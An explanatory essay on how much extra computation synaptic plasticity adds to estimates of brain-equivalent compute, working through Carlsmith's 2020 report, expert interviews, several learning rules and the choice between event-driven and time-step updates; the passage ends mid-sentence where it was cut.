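# The extra computation for synaptic plasticity in estimates of brain compute

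## What is being estimated, and the cost of a brain that does not learn

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain usually start by counting the signals that pass between brain cells and assigning a little arithmetic to each one. This method treats the connections between cells as fixed, but in a living brain they change with experience. These changes, called synaptic plasticity, are a large part of how people learn and remember, so a full estimate must also include the extra computation for learning.

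In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for that allowance is that learning takes 1 to 100 basic arithmetic operations each time a nerve impulse reaches a connection. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He allows the same range for passing the impulse on, so on his view learning does not change the order of magnitude of the answer. He also calls the computation needed for learning one of the largest uncertainties in this method.

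### Spikes, synapses and FLOPs

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre. The fibre typically meets other cells at synapses, which are gaps of about 20 nanometres. The spike releases chemicals that cross the gap and shift the voltage of the neuron on the far side. The expected size of that shift is the synapse's weight.

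Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most of the accounting uses this unit. A neuron with a thousand outgoing synapses produces a thousand spikes through synapses each time it fires.

For computers, the unit of computation is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The notation 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros. For scale, the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

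### The question and the sum

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, given the right software (which, he stresses, may be very hard to create). This could be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The question concerns only inputs and outputs, so it leaves out consciousness. It also assumes adequate memory and communication speed, so a real machine with enough FLOP/s could still fail if it lacked either.

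He tries several methods. The one in which learning gets its own budget works upward from the brain's mechanisms, and it rests on a simplifying principle: a process inside a cell matters to the task only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signalling can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. That gives a sum with three terms:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

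Standard neuron signalling is the textbook process just described. It consists of transmission at synapses and the mechanism that determines whether each neuron fires. The last term covers everything else that might carry information, such as slower chemical messengers that spread through the tissue, glia (non-neuronal cells), and direct electrical contacts between cells.

The first term is the computation needed to run a static network, a model brain whose weights and firing rules never change. Many proposed estimates of the learning term are multiples of this first term, so they depend on its value.

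### How many spikes arrive

The static estimate needs a number of synapses and an average firing rate, and neither is well known.

Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to count without an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Carlsmith uses 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, extrapolates a narrower range from about 1.4e14 synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex takes up around 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if they are distributed in proportion to energy use, which gives a range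 of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14. Both distributions are guesses, and the group knew of no convincing estimates of synapse density outside the cortex to use instead.

Estimates of average firing rates are now much lower than in older estimates of brain computation, many of which assumed about 100 spikes per second. The strongest evidence for lower rates is metabolic. Carlsmith gives it the most weight, especially a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the cortex's energy supply supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even with parameters that all understate the energy a spike uses, the calculation gave only 0.94. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

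AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends the cortical figure to the whole brain. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, the brain-wide rate is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or about 0.29 spikes per second.

Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, but they are known to be biased upward because an electrode easily misses a neuron that stays quiet during the experiment. By some estimates about 90% of neurons are that quiet, so the average over the detected cells could be about ten times too high. AI Impacts settles on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith on 0.1 to 1.

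The multiplication is then short:

- Low end: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1e13 spikes through synapses per second.
- High end: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

Multiplying the average number of synapses per neuron by the average firing rate assumes that neurons with many outgoing synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. If the well-connected neurons fired unusually rarely or often, the product would be wrong even if both averages were right.

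These inputs date from 2020 or earlier, but recent work uses much the same ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 86 billion neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Its most precise synapse figure, 164 trillion in the neocortex with an uncertainty of 17%, comes from a 2001 count. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also uses 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, but for the cortex alone. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's preferred overall figure instead of these inputs.

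Newer microscopy studies have measured synapse density in small regions of cortex. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe. Earlier work found 0.42 in a neighbouring area. *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* gives about 0.53 for the top layer of the temporal neocortex, with wide variation and large differences between layers. Neither paper counts synapses across the whole brain, but a gap of about 30% between two patches of cortex is small compared with the tenfold range in estimates of the total.

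Zanichelli and colleagues cite typical average baseline firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in human recordings, and 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during tasks. Many of these recordings come from clinical patients, and they are also biased towards active cells. Dividing by ten to correct for this bias would lower the baseline to 0.05 to 0.4 spikes per second, but the factor of ten is itself rough. Using 4 spikes per second without this correction would raise Carlsmith's high-end count fourfold.

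### What each spike costs in a fixed network

In the simplest model, one FLOP per spike through a synapse is enough, because the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage.

Adding a synapse's weight for each spike requires no multiplication, because a spike is all-or-nothing and the weight would only ever be multiplied by 1 or 0. Artificial neural networks do multiply each input by a weight before adding, but a graded input is more like a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey. Spread over those spikes, the multiplication and addition come to fewer than two operations per spike. The arithmetic also need not be very precise. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

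Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike releases neurotransmitter only with some probability, which ranges from below 0.1 at some release sites to above 0.9 at others. The effect on the receiving neuron also lasts some milliseconds, as channels in its membrane open and then close, and it can matter whether two such effects overlap. Sarpeshkar (2010) estimated 40 FLOPs per spike for this time course alone. Carlsmith doubts that the randomness adds much, and two of his experts thought that the time course could be summarised with little computation or left out. He still sets his high end at 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for things he may have missed.

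The estimate for transmission therefore ranges from 1e13 × 1 to 1e15 × 100, or 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Two of the four orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about how many spikes arrive, and the other two from uncertainty about how much detail is needed to model each one.

The budget includes no computation for a synapse between spikes. That seems fair for a fixed weight, since there is nothing to compute. But this omission matters a good deal for learning, because a changing weight might need updating between spikes, and simulations that update every synapse each millisecond require far more computation.

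The estimate for firing decisions covers a similar range. Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, but a model may have to update each neuron's voltage every millisecond, while each synapse is assumed to receive a spike only once a second or less. These two factors roughly cancel. Simple "integrate-and-fire" models, which add up inputs until they cross a threshold, take about 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The much more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of different ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. He thinks the top of that range is probably more than the task needs.

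### A worked example

Because these ranges are so wide, we use one set of round numbers. Suppose a brain has 3e14 synapses and each receives one spike every three seconds, which makes 1e14 spikes through synapses per second. If each of these takes 1 FLOP, the static network needs 1e14 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of a V100.

The inputs are close to the AI Impacts figures (at most 3.2e14 synapses, and 0.29 spikes per second), and the spike count is in the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale. The example leaves out firing decisions. Even with the least compute-intensive integrate-and-fire model, at 5 FLOPs per millisecond per neuron, 1e11 neurons would add 5e14 FLOP/s, five times as much as the synapses. The example is still useful for estimating the compute for learning, because most plasticity happens at synapses and the compute it needs is easiest to state per spike through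 a synapse. One extra FLOP per spike through a synapse adds 1e14 FLOP/s, and a hundred add 1e16.

### What the static network leaves out

The brain in the example could react to things but could never acquire a lasting skill. Current hardware estimates have the same gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two kinds of brain emulation. The more complex one includes some short-lived changes at synapses, but neither includes long-term plasticity, so, as they point out, neither could form new memories.

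Carlsmith's learning term covers several kinds of change:

- Short-term plasticity: a synapse becomes stronger or weaker for a period of hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, for instance because calcium has built up in it.
- Long-term plasticity: the change in weight lasts longer than that. This is the leading candidate for how experience leaves a durable mark on a circuit.
- Meta-plasticity: the synapse's way of changing itself changes, so that the same activity has a different effect on the weight than it had before.
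- Intrinsic plasticity: the neuron's own excitability shifts, for example through a new firing threshold, and the same input then produces more or fewer spikes.
- Growth and loss: new synapses and neurons form, and old ones disappear.

Many things influence synaptic changes, including spikes on both sides of the synapse, chemicals that act on groups of cells, glia, and gene activation. Some of the chemical signals could equally belong under "other signalling mechanisms", and Carlsmith notes that the compute estimate for learning may already cover part of what they do.

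A machine could match the brain on many tasks without all of this. Someone who already knows how to tie a shoe can do it while learning very little, and many tasks end before the slower changes take effect. (Short-term plasticity is a partial exception, since it is fast and may support working memory, which many brief tasks use.) If the aim were only to run skills already installed, most of the learning term could be dropped. But Carlsmith's question covers any task the brain can do, including picking up a new skill over weeks or months, and a compute budget without learning would not be enough for that.

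A group of neurons might hold a piece of information for a while by keeping one another firing, with every weight unchanged. The static estimate already includes those spikes, so adding them again under "learning" would count them twice. Learning requires extra computation only when activity changes the network itself.

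## Counting the operations in one synaptic update

Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so there is no established count of the operations in one synaptic change. Carlsmith lists several candidate learning rules and estimates how much computation each would require. He says he did not investigate them in much depth, and most of his figures come from experts he consulted. Open Philanthropy published notes from several of those conversations, and the formulas are short enough that readers can check some of the figures directly. The counts below assume that a synapse updates once for each spike that reaches it.

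### Hebbian rules

Hebbian rules are the classic family. They change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and many versions add a third factor that reflects how well things went. Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, gives an example in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*: if both neurons were active, and dopamine arrived in the last three seconds or so, strengthen the synapse. In numbers, a three-factor rule looks like this:

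Change in weight = learning rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity × error signal

The update multiplies four numbers: the learning rate, the presynaptic activity, the postsynaptic activity and the error. The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. The presynaptic neuron sends the spike and the postsynaptic neuron receives it. Multiplying four numbers takes three operations, and adding the result to the old weight makes 4 FLOPs. The learning rate, the postsynaptic activity and often the error are the same for every synapse on a neuron, so a program can save some operations by multiplying those once per neuron. But "activity" usually means a running record of recent spikes, and updating that record takes an operation or two.

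Chris Eliasmith, who built SPAUN, a simulation of 6.5 million neurons, often uses a rule of this kind in his large models. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he estimates that it takes three to five operations per synapse. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, also expects a small number of FLOPs per spike through a synapse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, he says the general outlines of plasticity are known and conceptually fairly simple, though he thinks the details may be hard to get right.

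The top of Eliasmith's range is 5 operations per spike through a synapse. At 1e14 such spikes per second, as in the worked example, this comes to 5e14 FLOP/s. That is five times the compute needed to pass the spikes on, and about the same as the least compute-intensive model of firing decisions.

This count leaves out the computation needed to produce the error signal. If the signal is a chemical such as dopamine that spreads over many cells, a great many synapses share one number, and producing it adds almost no computation per synapse. But one shared number doesn't show which synapses were responsible for a mistake, and working that out for each neuron takes more computation.

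### Gradient descent and its rivals

Gradient descent gives every synapse its own correction. It starts from a loss function, which measures how badly the network did, and finds the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method in machine learning, finds all the slopes in a single sweep backwards from the network's output.

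Konrad Kording, of the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that learning in the brain takes as much compute as processing does, because going forwards through a network takes roughly as much compute as going backwards (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*). The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter also guesses that a system that learns needs twice the compute of one that does not, because that is roughly the overhead of the algorithms already known to work in large systems (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*). He also mentions work on automatic differentiation, in which software computes derivatives from a program's own code, with an overhead of six at worst.

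Machine-learning engineers usually count the backward pass as twice as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the total three times the forward pass. For a single weight, the forward pass multiplies the input by the weight and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass multiplies the error by the weight and adds the result to the error of the previous neuron, which takes 2 FLOPs. It also multiplies the error by the original input and adds the result to a running total, which is the slope, for another 2 FLOPs. A factor of two fits a count that includes only one of these two backward steps, though Kording and Pearlmutter were both speaking roughly. In the worked example, the difference between a factor of two and a factor of three is 1e14 FLOP/s, which hardly matters when the number of spikes is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

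Blake Richards, of McGill University, allows more for learning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, his best guess is that learning adds an order of magnitude to roughly 1 FLOP per spike, or about 1e15 FLOP/s in the worked example, though he says the true figure could be higher or lower. He also describes backpropagation as adding only a small constant factor, so an order of magnitude seems to leave some room for error.

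Researchers have long disputed whether the brain does anything like backpropagation. The textbook version requires neurons early in the chain to have precise information about the strengths of synapses much further along. Guerguiev and colleagues write, in a 2017 paper that Carlsmith quotes, that no known physiological mechanism could deliver this information, but that several newer algorithms learn without it. Zador is sceptical of the proposals for backpropagation in the brain. Marblestone is more sympathetic, and describes theories in which different parts of a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, handle the forward and backward signals.

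This dispute has a limited effect on a compute estimate. An algorithm that sends errors back through substitute connections, instead of exact copies of the forward ones, still has to multiply and add at each connection. Marblestone expects both three-factor rules and backpropagation-like methods to fall within one or two orders of magnitude of 1 FLOP per spike.

Perturbation methods don't need a backward pass. They make small random changes to the network, keep the ones that lead to reward and drop the ones that lead to punishment. If they change the weights, each synapse needs a random number and about three operations per trial: apply the change, multiply it by the gain or loss in reward, and add the result to the weight. Node perturbation changes the neurons instead, so it needs fewer random numbers. Carlsmith puts the total compute for node perturbation at less than twice that of the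 static network.

One reward reflects the combined effect of every random change, so the more changes there are, the harder it is to tell which of them helped. Richards notes that these methods take longer to converge as a network grows. An estimate in FLOP/s leaves out this extra time, because it measures operations per second and not how many seconds of practice the machine needs. A machine that computed little each second would still not match the brain at learning if it needed far more practice to learn the same skill.

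Richards favours a learning method with costs like backpropagation's, partly because people learn many tasks that evolution could not have prepared them for, and from comparatively little data. Zador thinks that evolution wired in much of what matters for intelligence. If he is right, people have less to learn and Richards's argument is somewhat weaker, although Zador does not argue for perturbation methods.

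Second-order methods can choose better steps because they use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, tracking how the slope for one weight shifts when another weight changes. But Richards says that their compute per step grows as a polynomial in the number of neurons and synapses. A full table of curvatures has an entry for every pair of weights, which is 9e28 entries for 3e14 synapses. Carlsmith thinks that matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to take more than 1e21 FLOP/s, and computing each entry once a second, at one FLOP per entry, would take 90 million times that.

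Engineers have approximations of second-order methods that take less computation, but there is little reason to think the brain needs them. When Carlsmith asked in 2019 and 2020, Marblestone had seen no proposal for how the brain could implement a second-order method. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it extremely implausible that the brain implements one, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*.

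### Short-term plasticity

The rules so far change the weight permanently, or until further learning changes it again. Short-term plasticity wears off within seconds and involves no error signal. It is usually described with the Tsodyks-Markram model, which adds two variables, x and u, to a synapse. *A tale of two stories*, a 2011 paper on how glial cells regulate synapses, interprets x as the share of neurotransmitter available for release and u as the probability that an available packet of it is released when a spike arrives. The model gives the average release and leaves out the randomness.

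Brian's *Short-term plasticity*, a page in the manual for a program that simulates spiking networks, gives the equations. Between spikes both variables drift back to their resting values:

- dx/dt = (1 − x) / τd
- du/dt = (U − u) / τf

Here τd and τf are the recovery times, and U is the resting value of u. Each spike then has three effects, in this order:

- The spike acts with strength w × u × x, where w is the ordinary weight.
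- x becomes x × (1 − u), because the spike has used up some neurotransmitter.
- u becomes u + U × (1 − u), which makes the next release more likely.

The three steps at a spike take 6 operations if the program computes 1 − u only once. The program must also compute how much each variable has recovered since the last spike. It does this by finding the elapsed time, dividing it by each recovery time, taking two exponentials, and performing 3 operations on each variable. The total is 15 operations and two exponentials, whose values the program could read from a table. In the worked example, the 15 operations alone come to 1.5e15 FLOP/s.

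Carlsmith says that short-term plasticity needs at least a few FLOPs per spike, and suggests that 1 to 10 would cover various estimates. Computing the equations as written takes somewhat more than that, but the count is easy to reduce. For example, *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) holds u constant, which is a fair approximation when u recovers quickly compared with the gap between spikes. Then only x needs updating, which takes 7 operations and one exponential.

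More computation can be saved if all of a neuron's outgoing synapses behave alike. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) keeps one u and one x per sending neuron, not per synapse. With 3,000 synapses per neuron, as in the worked example, updating these variables then adds almost no computation, leaving at most one extra multiplication per spike at each synapse. Real neurons may not allow this simplification. Brian's version comes from Markram and colleagues' 1998 paper, *Differential signaling via the same axon of neocortical pyramidal neurons*, and as the title suggests, one neuron's synapses can respond differently to the same spikes. A model might therefore need a separate pair of variables for each type of target. Both 2026 papers are about modelling choices, so they show how little computation the rule can take, but they don't establish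 which version the brain uses.

At the average firing rate, short-term plasticity would have little effect. The robot's synapses recover with a time constant of half a second, so less than 1% of the depletion remains after a three-second gap. The effect depends on spikes that arrive close together, so a program could skip the update after a long gap.

### Synapses with more than one timescale

When a synapse stores its long-term state as a single number, a weight that changes easily lets new memories soon overwrite old ones, while a weight that resists change preserves old memories but records new ones only faintly. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, explain that this trade-off is severe when a synapse's strength has limits, as any physical strength must. For synapses with only two possible strengths, the number of memories they can store grows with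 the logarithm of the number of synapses if the synapses change easily, and with its square root if they are rigid.

The proposed remedy gives each synapse a chain of variables, from fast to slow, which behave like the liquid levels in a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker represents the synapse's weight, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The later beakers are wider and their tubes narrower, so a brief change barely reaches them, while a lasting one gradually changes their levels. Liquid also flows back, so if something new disturbs the first beaker, the later ones slowly return it towards its old level. The synapse can therefore respond quickly to new events without losing its longer history. In this model, the number of memories that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

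For the beaker at position k, with liquid level u(k), the equation is:

C(k) × du(k)/dt = g(k−1) × [u(k−1) − u(k)] + g(k) × [u(k+1) − u(k)]

C(k) is the area of the beaker and g(k) is the width of the tube to the next one. (These levels are unrelated to the u of short-term plasticity.) Each beaker has twice the area of the one before and each tube half the width, so each variable is about four times slower than the one before. Covering timescales from one second to 80 years therefore takes only about 16 variables.

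One update takes about 5 operations per variable: a subtraction to find the difference from the next level, then two multiplications and two additions to apply the flows on either side. A chain of 30 variables would take 150 FLOPs per spike if every variable updated each time, or 1.5e16 FLOP/s in the worked example. But the slow variables barely change between spikes. If each variable updates a quarter as often as the one before, the average is 5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...), or about 7 FLOPs per spike, regardless of the chain's length.

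Benna and Fusi worked with random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every synapse, so their result does not show that the chain helps with real tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018) tested whether it does in artificial networks that learn by trial and error. The networks alternated between two simple games, Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Catcher (catching falling fruit), switching every 20,000 rounds. In one network, every parameter was a chain of 30 variables. The control networks had ordinary parameters and a range of learning rates.

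All the control networks learned Cart-Pole at first. After training on Catcher, they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all, whereas the network with chains relearned it quickly every time. The team also trained networks on one game at a time, using only the latest experience without replaying stored ones. None of the controls could keep playing Cart-Pole well, but the network with chains usually learned to play it perfectly. Every network did well at Catcher, and the controls learned slightly faster. In early trials on larger networks playing Atari games, the chains made it harder to match the controls' performance. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, cites the Cart-Pole results as a sign that such synapses reduce forgetting. Evidence from harder tasks is still needed to support including the extra variables.

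Despite the 30 variables (Carlsmith calls all 30 extra, but the first is the weight itself), the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, mainly because it used a shortcut. The networks learned from batches of 64 experiences, and instead of updating the chains 64 times, the program took one step 64 times as long. By the count above, that spreads 150 operations over 64 updates, or a little over 2 for each. Running time also includes work that the chains do not affect, such as simulating the game, and depends on how fast the hardware moves data. The number of operations for a full update, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of variables.

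Carlsmith therefore gives a loose range of 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one parameter per synapse, and calls it very uncertain. He says he could raise his compute budget if persuaded by arguments that simple rules fail at something, such as retaining old skills, while a more complex but biologically plausible rule succeeds.

Richards points out that the dense molecular machinery on the receiving side of a synapse could in principle add many orders of magnitude of compute. Disturbing those molecules alters plasticity, but he notes that their main function might just be to hold one weight steady, which is itself difficult for a biological system. Marblestone would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, because a synapse can hold only a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy.

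### Twice what?

Several of these estimates are multipliers, so the computation they add depends on the baseline. Doubling a baseline of 1 FLOP per spike adds 1 FLOP, while doubling a baseline of 100 FLOPs adds 100. Pearlmutter found the 100-FLOP baseline with a factor of two for learning fairly reasonable overall. The table applies three multipliers to both baselines, using the worked example's 1e14 spikes per second.

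| Total cost relative to the static network | Extra for learning, 1-FLOP baseline | Extra for learning, 100-FLOP baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Pearlmutter, Kording) | 1 FLOP per spike, 1e14 FLOP/s | 100 FLOPs per spike, 1e16 FLOP/s |
| 3 times (usual machine-learning count) | 2 FLOPs per spike, 2e14 FLOP/s | 200 FLOPs per spike, 2e16 FLOP/s |
| 30 times (Carlsmith's high figure for the chain model) | 29 FLOPs per spike, 2.9e15 FLOP/s | 2,900 FLOPs per spike, 2.9e17 FLOP/s |

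Carlsmith's ceiling of 100 FLOPs per spike for learning covers every entry in the middle column but only the first in the last column. He acknowledges that multiplying a high baseline would give larger numbers. Whether to multiply depends on what the baseline includes. If much of it is used to compute the time course of each signal, learning doubles the compute only if the learning rule requires the same detail.

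Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate avoids the problem by giving learning a fixed number of operations. As Carlsmith quotes it, each spike takes at least 10 FLOPs for learning, 40 for the time course and at least 1 for multiplying by the weight. Learning therefore adds about a quarter to the FLOPs for the other two. If a model can leave out the time course, learning takes ten times as many FLOPs as the multiplication, but its total in the worked example is still 1e15 FLOP/s.

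## Deciding how often each synapse must be updated

The counts above assume event-driven updates, in which a program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. With time-step updates, the program updates every synapse at every tick of a simulation clock. In the worked example, 5 operations per spike come to 5e14 FLOP/s, while 5 operations every millisecond at all 3e14 synapses come to 1.5e18 FLOP/s. The second figure is 3,000 times the first because a spike reaches each synapse once every three seconds, or once every 3,000 ticks. Replacing the 5-operation rule with the full chain of 30 variables, at 150 operations per update, multiplies the computation by only 30.

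Carlsmith considers counting time steps instead of spikes one of the most salient ways to reach a much higher estimate. With his 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, one FLOP per synapse per millisecond comes to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Kording told Open Philanthropy that most of the computing burden might come from the brain's need to update itself "every second, or every couple of milliseconds", though artificial systems might need to do less of this. At 5 operations per synapse per update, updating every second takes 1.5e15 FLOP/s, and updating every two milliseconds takes 7.5e17 FLOP/s.

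### Lasting changes are slow

Growth is the clearest case of a change that a program could compute rarely. Zuo and colleagues (2005), whom Carlsmith cites, followed dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron's dendrites where many synapses sit, in adult mice. Over two weeks, 3% to 5% of the spines disappeared and a similar share formed. If the worked example's synapses turned over at 5% every two weeks, the brain would replace about 12 million of them per second. A program could then use 8 million FLOPs for each replacement before the total reached 1e14 FLOP/s, the compute needed to pass the spikes on. Erik De Schutter, another of Carlsmith's experts, noted that networks can rewire over tens of minutes. Even if 5% of synapses turned over every 20 minutes, the program could use 8,000 FLOPs for each replacement before reaching the same total.

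Changes to existing synapses are faster than this, but many still take much longer than a spike. Some require the cell to build new receptors or ion channels, which probably takes a lot of resources compared with passing on a spike, although Carlsmith has no figures for it. In 1973, Bliss and Lømo produced lasting strengthening with trains of stimulation that went on for several seconds. The chemical cascades that some neuromodulators set off take seconds or longer, and biologists describe gene activation within minutes as rapid. Memories also need some stability, which is why Benna and Fusi use a chain of variables.

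Carlsmith concludes that the compute needed for learning might well be "in the noise" compared with that for transmission, though he finds the arguments for this suggestive but not airtight. One reason for caution is that fast and slow processes interact in living tissue. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told him that the customary separation between them partly reflects what experimenters can measure and modellers can simulate.

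### Fast variables behind a slow weight

Carlsmith himself raises a more direct objection, that a weight may change rarely while the variables that determine the change themselves change quickly. In many three-factor rules, for example, activity on both sides of a synapse leaves a temporary mark called an eligibility trace. The weight changes only if a reward or error signal arrives while the trace lasts. A program has to track every trace, including the many that are followed by no such signal.

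Some of these variables need precise timing. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse typically strengthens if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the spike arrives shortly after. The closer together the two spikes are, the larger the change. Bhalla (2014), in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, says this requires the synapse to discriminate times "of the order of a few milliseconds". That seems to require time steps of a millisecond or less.

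It doesn't, at least for the usual form of the rule. Suppose that each spike adds 1 to a trace x, which then decays at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −x / τ

Here τ is the time constant, say 20 milliseconds. A program with a one-millisecond clock multiplies x by exp(−1/20) at every tick. After n ticks it has done n multiplications, and together they amount to multiplying once by exp(−n/20). The program can therefore do nothing until something happens at time t, and then bring the trace up to date from its value at the last update, time s:

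x(t) = x(s) × exp(−(t − s)/τ)

This is the same catch-up step as in short-term plasticity, and it takes the same work however long the gap was. It also loses no precision. A spike that arrived 15 milliseconds ago leaves a trace of 0.47, and one that arrived 17 milliseconds ago leaves 0.43, so the two still have different effects under the rule, although the program computed nothing in between. The result can be more accurate than updating at every clock tick, because spike times need not be rounded to the nearest tick.

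Fine timing therefore does not by itself justify the factor of 3,000. The factor is justified only if the program cannot work out the state at the next event from the state at the last one.

### Where the shortcut runs into trouble

STDP also depends on when the receiving neuron fires. Each time it fires, the rule requires a change at all of its incoming synapses. In the worked example, this adds another 1e14 updates per second, which doubles the total to 1e15 FLOP/s. A program can store the neuron's recent firing times in a list and postpone each synapse's update until the next spike arrives there, because nothing uses the synapse's weight before then.

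Reward signals look worse, because a broadcast chemical reaches a vast number of synapses at once. If a program updated all 3e14 synapses ten times a second to take account of dopamine, 5 operations each would come to 1.5e16 FLOP/s. But when the trace decays exponentially, the synapses can share most of this work. Let R(u) be the strength of the signal at time u, and η the learning rate. The weight change that a synapse has built up since its last spike, at time s, is:

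Δw = η × x(s) × exp(s/τ) × [A(t) − A(s)], where A(t) = ∫ R(u) × exp(−u/τ) du, taken from 0 to t

A does not depend on the synapse, so the program computes it once and uses it for all the synapses that receive the signal. To update a synapse, the program needs only the value of A at that synapse's last spike and the current value. (In practice, the program would reset the starting time periodically, because exp(s/τ) soon becomes enormous.) If the signal differs from neuron to neuron, the program needs only one running total per neuron, still thousands of times fewer than one per synapse.

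Frequent updates are harder to avoid when the dynamics are non-linear. In some models, a synapse's weight changes when calcium on the receiving side crosses a threshold. The calcium enters through channels whose opening depends on the local voltage, which shifts whenever a neighbouring synapse receives a spike. In general, no formula gives the state at one spike directly from the state at the previous one. Knowing the calcium level at both spikes also isn't enough to tell whether it crossed the threshold in between, so the program has to calculate the level step by step.

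Even then, the program may not have to update the synapse at every time step. If the interaction matters only for 100 milliseconds after each spike, the program takes 100 steps per spike instead of 3,000. The table compares this schedule with the others, using the worked example and 5 operations per update.

| When the program updates a synapse | Updates per second, whole brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
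| When a spike arrives | 1e14 | 5e14 |
| When a spike arrives or the receiving neuron fires | 2e14 | 1e15 |
| Once a second | 3e14 | 1.5e15 |
| Every millisecond for 100 milliseconds after each arriving spike | 1e16 | 5e16 |
| Every millisecond | 3e17 | 1.5e18 |
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | 3e18 | 1.5e19 |

Non-linear dynamics would probably also need more than 5 operations per step, so 5e16 is a low figure for that case.

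### What simulators do

Large simulations often update neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when spikes occur. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this in a 2009 simulation of the cortex. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*. Simulators typically advance a neuron's equations in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At 3 spikes per second, about 3,000 such steps pass between two spikes at a given synapse, and the synapse can skip them. But a neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses receives a spike about every 0.03 milliseconds, so it has no steps to skip.

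In their own work, they tested whether a fairly demanding learning rule can be event-driven, with each synapse updated only when a spike arrives. The rule, e-prop, approximates backpropagation in networks of spiking neurons by combining an eligibility trace at each synapse with an error signal from the output neurons. The original program updated everything at each time step. The new version, written for the simulator NEST, stores the history of the error signals and of the receiving neuron's state, which a synapse retrieves when a later spike arrives. The two versions learned about equally well on two small tasks, generating a pattern and accumulating evidence. Small rounding differences built up, because one extra spike can set off a cascade of others, but they did not prevent learning. The event-driven version also learned to classify handwritten digits recorded as spikes, and the team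 ran networks of up to 2 million neurons.

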